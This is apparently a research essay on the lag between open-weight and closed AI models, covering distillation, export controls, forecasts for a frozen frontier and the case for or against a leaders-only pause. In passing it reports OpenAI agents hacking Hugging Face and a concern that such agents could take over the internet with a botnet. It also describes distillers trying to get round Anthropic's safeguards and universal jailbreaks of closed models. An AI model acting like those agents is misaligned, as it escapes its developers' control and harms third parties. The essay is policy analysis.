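Developers can also concentrate on the skills that popular benchmarks test, which shrinks the measured lag more than the lag in real use. Clark notices some brittleness in Kimi K3 despite its exceptionally strong scores. *Open and Closed Models Are on Different Exponentials* (Interconnects, 2026) reports that many businesses want to switch to open models but find them too weak on tasks unlike those in training. Its author, Lambert, expects open-model developers to eventually stop chasing Claude and GPT on the Artificial Analysis index and look for cheaper, more specialised uses.

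### Did distillation leave Kimi K3 weak at building exploits?

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on ExploitBench. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but few working exploits. A model trained on it might match Claude in most fields but not in writing exploits. The closed models that K3 trailed had their safeguards switched off for the test, so they could show abilities that Moonshot could not easily have copied.

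Infobae reports that Z.ai first tried to extract cyber abilities from Fable, Anthropic's best public model, then gave up because the defences were too strong and turned to Claude Opus 4.6. Fable's safeguards seem to have stopped at least one company from copying those skills from it.

But Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in August. It also solved some tasks in Anthropic's internal test that Opus 4.6 could not. If Z.ai had only Opus 4.6 to copy cyber skills from, some of that ability must have come from elsewhere, probably Z.ai's own training. A follower can evidently become good at building exploits without many examples from the best closed model. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) had already used the cyber skills of an earlier model, GLM 5.1, to dispute the White House's claim that distilled models can't fully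 match the originals.

There are simpler explanations for K3's score. Closed models became much better at building exploits only in April, so any model released in July might have trailed them in that area. Moonshot may also have focused its limited compute on coding and office work. CNAS points out that such choices produce the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as distillation, so benchmark scores alone can't distinguish the two.

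K3 beat earlier open models on Irregular's long attack scenarios, so it wasn't weak at every cybersecurity task. The Decoder's explanation is plausible for exploit building, but the evidence is circumstantial, and GLM-5.3 shows that any such weakness can be temporary.

### Will the advantages last?

A shortage of chips is the most obvious threat to the followers. US export controls have restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips since 2022, and Chan says Chinese developers talk about the shortage all the time. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that some restricted chips still reach them, and Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300s. Companies can also rent chips abroad.

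Ho guesses that the overall compute gap had not changed much by April 2026, which might be why the capability gap had stayed fairly steady. He thinks it is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres and China can't expand its own chip production quickly. After that, the outcome is less certain. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

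Anthropic argues that distillation makes export controls more important, because copying at scale also requires advanced chips. For fine-tuning, the requirement seems small. Training a model the size of Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, on 100 billion copied tokens would take

6 × 104 billion × 100 billion ≈ 6 × 10²² FLOP,

about 1% of the estimate for Kimi K2.5's training. The argument is stronger for reinforcement learning, where a model has to make many attempts of its own. Ho, following Lambert, expects followers to need large-scale reinforcement learning for broad reasoning ability however many answers they copy. If that stage keeps growing, a shortage of chips will hurt them more.

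Closed developers are also making copying harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the amount of data distillers collect has fallen by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

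Even a cut of that size might leave enough data to be useful. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90 to 99%, 1.5 to 15 million would remain. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 15 to 150 billion tokens, several times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1. The remaining data would be less useful if it no longer included Claude's reasoning, which the new safeguards mainly protect.

Followers have other sources of training data. The people who spoke to The Information said that Anthropic's defences had pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI. Tom's Hardware reports that some buyers obtain logs of conversations from legitimate accounts, a practice that is hard for a model's owner to detect. CNAS adds that once a company publishes a model with copied skills, others can freely distil from it. American companies can do this too. Thinking Machines reportedly used Kimi K2.5, among other models,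 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

A stronger defence would be to keep the best models from outsiders for longer. Lambert expects closed developers to delay releasing them through programming interfaces, partly to prevent distillation. Followers would then have to wait for a model to copy or do more of the exploration themselves. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that, if the distillation claims are true, open models have largely relied on work that closed developers paid for.

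Lambert's main argument is that companies will keep paying high prices for the best coding agents, which would fund further research at closed developers. Revenue from open models will be spread over many companies, and open-model developers may be unable to afford the growing cost of competing at the frontier. However, he doubts that closed developers will gain an insurmountable lead by using AI to speed up their own research, a possibility that worries Ho more. Lambert also admits in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that it is unclear where the gap will settle.

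The open frontier also depends on companies continuing to release their best models openly. Baidu began releasing open models after DeepSeek R1's success, but Alibaba keeps its strongest models closed and Meta has moved away from its commitment to openness. If Moonshot and Z.ai also closed their best models, open models could fall further behind even if Chinese developers kept pace with the frontier.

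## How soon would open models reach a frontier that stopped moving?

The forward-looking lag for a frozen frontier is how long open models would take to catch up if the developers of the best closed models stopped improving them while everyone else carried on. It runs from the day of the freeze until a developer publishes the weights of a model that scores at least as high as the best closed model did on that day.

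The published lag equals the time open models would need to reach a frozen frontier only if they cover the remaining ground as quickly as closed models did. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days and 31 points behind the closed frontier on the Progress Index on 3 December 2026. If the closed frontier had frozen that day, open models would have had to gain 31 points in 93 days to match the published lag. That is faster than closed models' own recent pace. The closed frontier was between 323 and 337 when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, so it gained 31 to 45 points over the next 177 days. At that pace, gaining 31 points takes four to six months.

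### Dividing the gap by the open models' pace

The simplest estimate divides the score gap by the speed of open models:

t = (C − O) / p,

where C is the frozen closed score, O is the best open score, and p is the number of points open models gain in a year. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led the ECI with 159.35. The best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.60, which left a gap of 7.75 points.

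Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, open models would need 6.6 months to close the gap. But open models improved more slowly, with the best open score rising by 9.4 points in the almost 11 months between the DeepSeek R1 update of May 2025 and Kimi K2.6, or 10.5 points a year. At that rate, they would need 8.9 months.

Both figures are well above the average lag of four months that Epoch AI reported for the same period. Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's lenient rule for catching up. Under the strict rule, the lag was six months, close to the 6.6 months calculated here. The rest of the difference comes from the open models' slower pace.

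By September, the same calculation gave a much shorter wait. Kimi K3 had raised the best open score to 157.33, and the closed leader, Claude Fable 5, was 5.15 points ahead. Kimi K3 also raised the open models' pace since May 2025 to 13.6 points a year, almost the same as the closed frontier's.

| Scores used | Gap | Wait at 14 points a year | Wait at the open models' own pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 models, May edition | 7.75 | 6.6 months | 8.9 months (10.5 a year) |
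| April 2026 models, September edition | 10.71 | 9.2 months | 12.7 months (10.1 a year) |
| Best models on 1 September, September edition | 5.15 | 4.4 months | 4.6 months (13.6 a year) |

The first two rows compare the same pair of models, but Epoch AI refitted the index between May and September. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro rose by more than two points, and its estimate for Kimi K2.6 fell slightly. At the open models' own pace, this revision adds almost four months to the wait, which is more than the choice between the two paces adds.

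The wait also starts at the latest open model's release, not at the freeze. Kimi K3 was announced on 16 July, so a 4.6-month wait would end in early December 2026, about three months after a freeze on 1 September.

If the frontier had stopped moving a few days later, the wait could have been much longer, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Epoch AI's trend line for earlier closed models reaches 165.3 on that date. If GPT-6 Astra had scored exactly that, the gap would have been eight points, and open models would have taken about seven months from Kimi K3's announcement to close it.

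### How long past records lasted

Past records require no extrapolation. The table lists each closed model that has set a record on the September edition of the ECI since reasoning models appeared, and the time until an open model scored higher. This is how long open models would have taken to pass a closed frontier frozen at that record, assuming open developers had released the same models on the same dates. Kimi K3 counts from 27 July, when its weights came out.

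| Closed record | Released | ECI | First open model to pass it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 months |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.67 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 7.2 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.63 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 3.8 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.06 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 months |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.51 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 months |
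| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | Kimi K2.6 | 8.4 months |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.29 | Kimi K2.6 | 6.4 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 | Kimi K3 | 8.2 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 | Kimi K3 | 7.5 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 | Kimi K3 | 5.7 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 | None by 1 September | Over 5.9 months |
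| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 | None by 1 September | Over 4.3 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | None by 1 September | Over 2.8 months |

Open models took an average of 6.9 months to pass the first ten records. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 passed the two GPT-5 models 13 days before Kimi K2.6 did, but Epoch AI didn't classify it as open or closed in its May table. Counting it would shorten the average by only about three days.

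A freeze would probably come some time after the last record was set, so part of the time open models need to catch up would already have passed. The remaining wait averaged 5.8 months across every possible freeze date from the release of o1-mini to the day before GPT-5.4 Pro, but it varied a lot. If closed models had frozen on 16 December 2024, the day before the full version of o1 came out, DeepSeek's R1 would have passed them five weeks later. If they had frozen with the release of o3, open models would have needed more than nine months.

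These waits are longer than most published lags partly because analysts often measure the lag on the day of an open release, when it is shortest. On 26 July 2026, the best open model was GLM-5.2, whose score Gemini 3 Pro had passed 250 days earlier. The next day, the release of Kimi K3's weights cut the lag to 144 days, but the wait for an open model to match Gemini 3 Pro had been 251 days.

The main weakness of these figures is that the closed frontier kept moving during every wait. While open developers were catching up with GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which gave open developers better models to copy and new evidence of what was possible. A real freeze would remove that help, so open models may take longer to catch up than they did in the past.

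### GPT-4's year at the top

The frontier came closest to standing still after GPT-4's release. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year from March 2023, while no later model has led for much more than three months. Claude 3 Opus, which ended GPT-4's lead, passed it by only 0.3 points.

At the start of that year, the best open model in the September edition was Meta's LLaMA-65B, 16.5 points behind GPT-4. Closed models without reasoning training gained about six points a year. At that pace, open models would have needed 33 months to catch up with GPT-4, but Llama 3.1 405B passed it after 16 months. Between LLaMA-65B and Llama 3.1 405B, open models gained 13.7 points a year, more than twice the closed frontier's pace.

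Extrapolating from the open models' own pace would have helped, but not reliably. Llama 2-70B came out on 18 July 2023 with a score of 113.6. Extending the line from LLaMA-65B through Llama 2-70B predicts that open models would match GPT-4 in another 15.5 months. Two days later, Stability AI released Stable Beluga 2, an open model that scored 116.8, and the same calculation with that model gives 6.4 months. Open models actually took 12 months to match GPT-4.

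The year GPT-4 spent at the frontier supports the view that open models would catch up quickly with a stationary target. But much of the gap closed because Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with more compute than OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. The leading open developers of 2026 have far less compute than their closed rivals.

### What compute alone would predict

Another estimate starts from that shortage of compute. Suppose the frozen model took r times as much training compute as a follower can afford. Each year, the compute needed to reach the frozen level falls by a factor k, the catch-up efficiency, and the follower's compute grows by a factor g. After t years, the remaining shortfall is r / (kg)ᵗ. The follower catches up when that equals one, so

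t = ln r / (ln k + ln g).

When g is 1, this is the earlier formula for a follower with constant compute, though there k was the shortfall and g was the efficiency.

The value of r is uncertain, because Epoch AI has no training-compute estimates for the best closed models of 2026. GPT-5 used perhaps 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, and Grok 4 perhaps 50 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro, so 16 is a plausible middle value. A rough guide to g is the growth in DeepSeek's estimated training compute, which rose almost threefold, to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in the 16 months between V3 and V4 Pro. That is a rate of about 2.2-fold a year.

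| Catch-up efficiency (k) | Wait if followers' compute is constant | Wait if it grows 2.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 months | 18 months |
| 6 | 19 months | 13 months |
| 60 | 8 months | 7 months |

Only the highest published estimate of k gives a wait close to the historical average of six or seven months. Turned around, the formula shows how large k would have to be to explain a wait of six months:

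kg = r^(1/t) = 16² = 256.

If g is 2.2, k would have to be about 116, which is larger than any published estimate. The formula must therefore leave out something that helps followers.

The figure of 16 may be too high, because the leaders don't always use their compute efficiently. V4 Pro came within a point of GPT-5 after eight and a half months, with about a seventh of the estimated compute. For that pair, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 15 a year, which is much more plausible than 116.

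Distillation could also shrink the shortfall. If it makes a follower's compute four times as effective, which fits Ho's tentative estimate for Epoch AI, the shortfall drops from 16-fold to fourfold. Open models would then catch up in six months with a k of only about seven. That is close to Epoch AI's central estimate of six, though that estimate probably already includes some distillation.

The measured wait could also be too short. *How far behind are open models?* reports that open models are eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks. With a shortfall of 16, a nine-month wait requires a k of about 18. The leaders also finish their models some time before release, so efficiency has longer to improve than the release dates suggest.

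Followers also make their own efficiency gains. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3's architecture delivers 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of compute, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). On the formula's logarithmic scale, that gain would cover a third of a sixteenfold shortfall. But the figure is the company's own, and "intelligence" has no agreed unit.

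The compute formula has too many uncertain inputs to predict a date well. It is mainly useful for showing how the wait would change if a freeze altered the conditions under which followers work.

### Does the freeze cover training, research or only releases?

If the leaders stopped releasing models but kept training them, open models could reach the public frontier on the usual schedule and still be well behind the leaders' internal models. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, so at least one unreleased model of this kind existed in 2026.

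SemiAnalysis estimates that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5. At its recent pace, the closed frontier gains about 4.4 ECI points in that time. This suggests that open models would need almost four more months to catch up if the frontier froze at the best model inside a laboratory rather than the best one on sale.

A freeze on training alone would have a similar effect. The leaders could still release models they had already finished, so the public frontier would keep rising for some months.

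The effect of a freeze also depends on what counts as training. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with further post-training. Moonshot published the two models' weights 100 days apart, while the closed models they matched in Raschka's data came out 131 days apart. Post-training alone therefore moved the open frontier through the same range of capability faster than the closed frontier had moved through it. A rule that banned only new pretraining runs would let the leaders keep improving their models this way, so the frontier would not really freeze.

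Stopping research would also slow followers down, because they would get no new methods from the leaders. They would still have everything the leaders had already published or revealed by accident. Methods that the leaders used in the frozen models but never disclosed would take longer to reproduce.

### Can followers still query the frozen models?

If distillation contributes a factor of four, losing it would raise the effective shortfall from a factor of four to a factor of 16. Since ln 16 is twice ln 4, the time needed to catch up would double from six months to a year.

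That is probably close to the upper end of the effect, because followers would keep the answers they had already collected and could train on open models that had learned from the same answers. A complete cut-off is also unlikely while the leaders still sell access to the public. Partial restrictions are more realistic. For example, thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation with GPT-6.2 Astra. Ho points out that the leaders could also offer their best models only to selected customers.

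If access continued, a freeze would give followers more time to copy the best closed model. Normally a better model comes out within a few months and replaces the one a follower is copying. During a freeze, the same model would stay the best available, so the follower could keep collecting its answers and fill gaps in the data. The answers might also get cheaper. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists input and output prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra, and a company that couldn't improve its models would have more reason to compete on price.

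The more the followers rely on copying, the more a cut-off would hurt them. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weaknesses in mathematics and cyber could be signs of distillation. If so, a cut-off would hurt Moonshot a lot, but uneven training could also explain both weaknesses.

### Will developers keep publishing weights?

Every estimate so far assumes that the best open developers will keep releasing the weights of their best models. Moonshot has done so after short delays. It released Kimi K3's weights 11 days after the model itself. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached Moonshot's paid service on 23 October, and the company kept its promise, quoted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), to publish the weights by 4 November. Delays of this length add less than two weeks to the wait.

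A company's decision not to publish a model's weights would matter much more. Without Kimi K3, the best open model in Epoch AI's September data would have been DeepSeek's August update of V4 Pro, at 155.18, assuming DeepSeek published the update's weights as it did the original's. The gap to Claude Fable 5 would have been 7.3 points instead of 5.15. At 13.6 points a year, open models would have matched Claude Fable 5 in late February 2027 instead of early December 2026, a delay of almost three months.

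Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, for example, passed Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI in May 2026, 69 days before Kimi K3's weights came out. Alibaba sold the earlier Qwen3-Max only as a service. If it did the same with Qwen3.7-Max, people who needed open weights waited 8.2 months for a model better than Gemini 3 Pro, although a Chinese developer had built one in six.

A freeze could make such decisions more common. A company that is five months behind gives up little by publishing its weights, since customers who want the best model will buy a closed one anyway. Once it catches up with the frozen leaders, it could charge the same prices as they do, but publishing the weights would let competitors sell the same model. Some developers might still publish, for influence or because their government wanted them to, but it would be risky to assume that developers would keep publishing as they do now.

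### Passing the frozen level

Once a follower has matched the frozen models, it has no stronger model to copy. Ho lists three ways for developers with little compute to compete, but only inventing better methods gives them a chance of taking the lead. He adds, however, that catching up first makes it easier to overtake later.

There is almost no evidence on how fast open models would advance once they caught up with a frozen frontier. None of the 23 records in Epoch AI's September data belongs to an open model. The nearest case is the summer of 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B briefly drew level with the best closed models. Open models had been improving by 13.7 points a year, but their pace fell to 9.7 between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. It picked up again when R1 scored 6.6 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 just 25 days later, but only after OpenAI had shown with o1 that reasoning training worked.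 Under a freeze, someone other than the leaders would have to make a discovery like that.

The first model to pass a frozen frontier might be closed. On 1 September 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had models that scored above Kimi K3. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, xAI's Grok 4.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 were within about two points of it. If OpenAI and Anthropic alone had stopped improving their models, any of these four companies could have taken the lead next, and a closed model from one of them would have given open developers a new model to follow.

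### Did the slowdown of 2026 test any of this?

OpenAI decided to slow its frontier development in August 2026, after one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. It still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), although Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* had suggested that GPT-6 Astra might be OpenAI's last major model for a while.

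OpenAI's best public model therefore did not change for 75 days. The previous interval, between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, was 56 days, so the slowdown is barely visible in the release dates. Seventy-five days is also shorter than any of the ten completed waits since September 2024.

An open model may nevertheless have passed OpenAI's best during that interval. Willison reports that Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on its Intelligence Index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 53. Moonshot published the weights 62 days after GPT-6 Astra came out and 13 days before its successor. The lead may depend on the version of the index, since the one rebuilt that month put Kimi K3.1 Pro much further behind the overall leader.

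Moonshot's result should not be credited to the slowdown, because Anthropic and Google kept releasing models and followers still had a moving frontier to learn from. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the same index, three points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Information's sources also claimed that Moonshot had trained its model on GPT-6 Astra's outputs. If that is true, the episode shows how quickly a follower can catch up with one company's model while it can still query that model, but it is little evidence of what would happen in a freeze that also cut off access.

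The lag shrank over the period, from 95 days at the release of Kimi K3's weights to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But lags at release have varied by more than that even without a pause at the frontier. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). A proper test would need all the leaders to stop advancing for at least six months.

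### How long would it take?

An open model would probably match the leaders on general benchmarks in about six months if every leader froze its released models but kept selling access to them, and at least one strong open developer kept publishing. All ten completed waits since September 2024 lasted roughly four to nine months. On unfamiliar tasks, the wait would probably be eight to ten months, judging by the private benchmarks.

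Such forecasts can easily be wrong, as Dborin's failed prediction of a tie on 3 December 2026 shows, although that prediction was about a moving frontier.

The estimate is most sensitive to the assumption that followers can keep learning from the leaders' models. If distillation makes the followers' compute four times as effective, losing access to those models would lengthen the estimate from six months to about a year.

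## What does the lag imply for a pause by the leading developers alone?

If only the leading developers paused, open models would probably match their frozen closed models within six months to a year. Anyone could then download a model as good as the best one on sale. Opponents of a leaders-only pause treat this as a strong objection, but it works only if the pause would leave people worse off than no pause would, since open models keep catching up either way.

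Few people want the leading developers to pause alone. In July 2026, over a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). According to Fortune (2026), they wanted a way to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that even supporters of a complete halt mostly want a mutual one.

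Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that developers keep training but slow down enough to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators confirm it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

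Amodei's proposals could still produce something close to a leaders-only pause. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a law that applies to frontier companies but not to smaller ones. Regulators could block a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. If the leaders reached that threshold first, they would have to stop while the developers behind them continued.

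### The case against, premise by premise

The objection based on the lag has five premises:

1. After a freeze, open-weight models would match the frozen closed models within months.
2. Nobody could monitor or withdraw those open models.
3. Some of the people who downloaded them would use them to do serious harm.
4. During the pause, defenders would have no closed model stronger than the frozen ones.
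5. A stronger closed model would protect defenders better than the extra time would.

If all five are true, a leaders-only pause makes people less safe.

The first premise rests mostly on measurement. In the past, open-weight models took four to nine months to match closed ones. But closed models kept improving during those months, so the premise also assumes that catching up would take about as long during a freeze.

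The second is close to certain, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Some open models also have little protection to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. Closed models have weaknesses too, but their developers can patch them. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any request, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

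Writing about Kimi K3 in July, Clark argued that most ideas about AI policy assume a few companies run the powerful models and can screen requests or check who their customers are. Open release takes away that control, though he also expected it to have many good effects, including a boom in new businesses.

The third premise is an assumption. The lag shows when a capability becomes available but not who will use it, and many would-be attackers lack the hardware to run the best open models privately. Some already use closed models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI to plan attacks, and the models they use are mostly closed.

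The fourth is true by definition if the leaders stop building better models, but it can be false if they only stop releasing them, because they could still give selected defenders early access.

The first three premises hold with or without a pause. Open models would reach today's closed level, nobody could recall them, and some people would misuse them. The case against pausing therefore depends on the last two premises, and hardly any data supports the fifth.

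Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI disagree about a related question, which is how well AI can defend against attacks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Delangue says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its defenses.

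Delangue and Papadatos were arguing about open models, not a pause, but both positions bear on the fifth premise. If Delangue is right, defenders can do a lot with open models and depend less on a stronger closed one. If Papadatos is right, many defenders are too slow to benefit from a better model every few months, and more time might help them more than better models would.

### Does a pause give defenders more time to prepare?

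AISI describes the lag in cyber capability as time for defenders to prepare. For example, a software company could use a new closed model to find and fix flaws in its own code before an open model can find them. AISI concluded that a lag of four to seven months leaves defenders little time.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has used a similar idea to argue for slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying that developers may have to pace AI to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

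A simple timeline shows why the same idea can support either side. Suppose a closed developer releases a model with capability X in month 0, open models reach X six months later, and closed models normally take six months to reach the next level, Y. The leading developers pause for a year right after the month 0 release. For simplicity, assume defenders can use any model on the day it comes out, while attackers have to wait for an open one.

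| | No pause | One-year pause, followers delayed by a year at Y | One-year pause, followers keep their pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders get X | Month 0 | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Attackers get X | Month 6 | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| Defenders get Y | Month 6 | Month 18 | Month 12 |
| Attackers get Y | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 12 |
| Preparation time for Y | 6 months | 6 months | None |

Without a pause, defenders get Y on the same day that attackers get X, so they stay one level ahead. With a pause, both sides have X from month 6. In the middle column they stay level for a year, and then defenders regain their advantage. In the last column defenders don't regain it, because an open model reaches Y six months before the leaders do.

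A pause delays the closed version of Y by its full length, but delays the open version only as much as it slows the followers. So

preparation time for Y = lag − length of pause + delay to followers.

If the leaders pause for three months and this slows followers by one month, defenders have 6 − 3 + 1 = 4 months to prepare for Y. A result of zero or less means they have no head start.

The pause can only help with X, because the closed model is already out and any delay to followers lengthens the six-month lag. If the leaders also stopped followers from copying their models, and this doubled the time to catch up, attackers would not get X until month 12. A leaders-only pause can therefore give defenders more time to prepare for today's capabilities but less for the next ones.

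Supporters of a pause could answer that this view of preparation is too narrow. In the middle column, attackers get Y a year later than they otherwise would, and defenders can spend that year using X to find and fix flaws. If Y mostly finds the same kinds of flaws as X, this would remove many of them, but the year would help much less if Y finds flaws that X can't. The large jump in cyber ability in April 2026 suggests that some new models do find flaws that earlier models can't.

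A pause on public releases alone would avoid much of the problem. Suppose the leaders finish Y on time and give it to defenders in month 6, but do not sell it until month 18. If followers keep their pace, defenders still have six months to prepare, as they would without a pause. If followers need to learn from the public version, defenders have 18 months. mtslive likewise notes in *America First* that publishing new capabilities more slowly need not slow progress inside the laboratories much.

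Such a scheme would help only the defenders whom the leaders chose, and small hospitals probably wouldn't be among them. It would also do nothing about accidents during training, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### Would the followers slow down too?

The table's middle column assumes that followers depend on the leaders. mtslive thinks this is very plausible, citing a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech of what has kept Moonshot and others so close to the frontier. If so, coordinated pacing in the US would probably slow open models elsewhere too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quotes Amodei making a similar point, that distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones but cannot make them equal or better.

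Past progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index partly supports this. Open models gained almost 14 points a year both when the closed frontier was moving slowly, after GPT-4, and when it was moving fast, in 2025 and 2026. So slow progress at the frontier did not slow open models while they were still behind. But after Llama 3.1 405B caught up with the frontier in 2024, the pace of open models fell to 9.7 points a year for five months.

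If the same thing happened during a pause, followers would reach X on time and then take longer to reach Y. Six months of frontier progress is about seven points, which takes almost nine months at the slower pace. Open models would then reach Y around month 15, while the leaders would reach it in month 18 after a one-year pause or month 12 after a six-month pause. On these numbers, the leaders could pause for up to about nine months and still reach Y first, though with a smaller head start than usual.

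The nine-month estimate relies heavily on one short episode, and open developers have changed a lot since 2024. Still, it seems more realistic than either extreme case in the table.

### Is a frozen frontier safer than a moving one?

Another argument for pausing is that it limits how powerful open models can become. In the example without a pause, attackers have X by month 6, Y by month 12 and something better still by month 18. If followers depend on the leaders, a one-year pause keeps attackers at X through month 18.

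Opponents of a pause can reply that it would hold back defenders too. This objection is serious in cybersecurity, because a defender with a stronger model may find and fix a flaw before an attacker can exploit it. It is weaker for biological attacks, because a better model can't protect people as easily as it can patch software, and an attacker's absolute ability matters more.

It is also weaker when the danger comes from the AI itself. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Being six months ahead of its competitors would not make a developer much safer if it accidentally created such a group. If nobody builds more capable models, the danger does not grow in this way.

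If only the leaders paused and a follower then passed their frozen capability level, the riskiest training would move to a company that had not agreed to any limits and might be less careful. The Next Web notes, for example, that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

### How much can the leaders do in a few months?

Amodei writes that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He thinks today's models can, and that even "an extra year or two" spent on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) would greatly reduce the danger.

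But a year or two is two to four times as long as a six-month lag. If only the leaders stopped, they could not gain that much time unless followers also slowed down. If the leaders slowed down instead of stopping, their lead would last longer, but still not long enough. In September, the best open model was about five points behind Claude Fable 5. If the leaders had halved their pace to seven points a year while open models kept gaining 13.6, open models would have caught up in a little over nine months.

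Shorter delays are easier for the leading developers to accept. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei's claim that the delay let the company put more people on security work and fix more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

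Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lag, so most of the lead would remain even if followers did not slow. The 18,000 fixes are harder to judge because the figure is Anthropic's own, and a count doesn't show how serious the problems were or how many the company would have fixed anyway. The fixes also protect Anthropic more than the hospitals and businesses that might be attacked with open models, although better security may make it harder to steal Anthropic's models.

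Amodei also suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. If the wait Amodei suggests delayed every new generation by its full length, two or three generations would use up a six-month lead. The delay would probably be shorter, because staff could continue the work with older models.

### Would a pause give China the lead?

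David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, draws the opposite lesson from the short lag. According to NDTV, he argued after Kimi K3's release that the US cannot risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has also opposed a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

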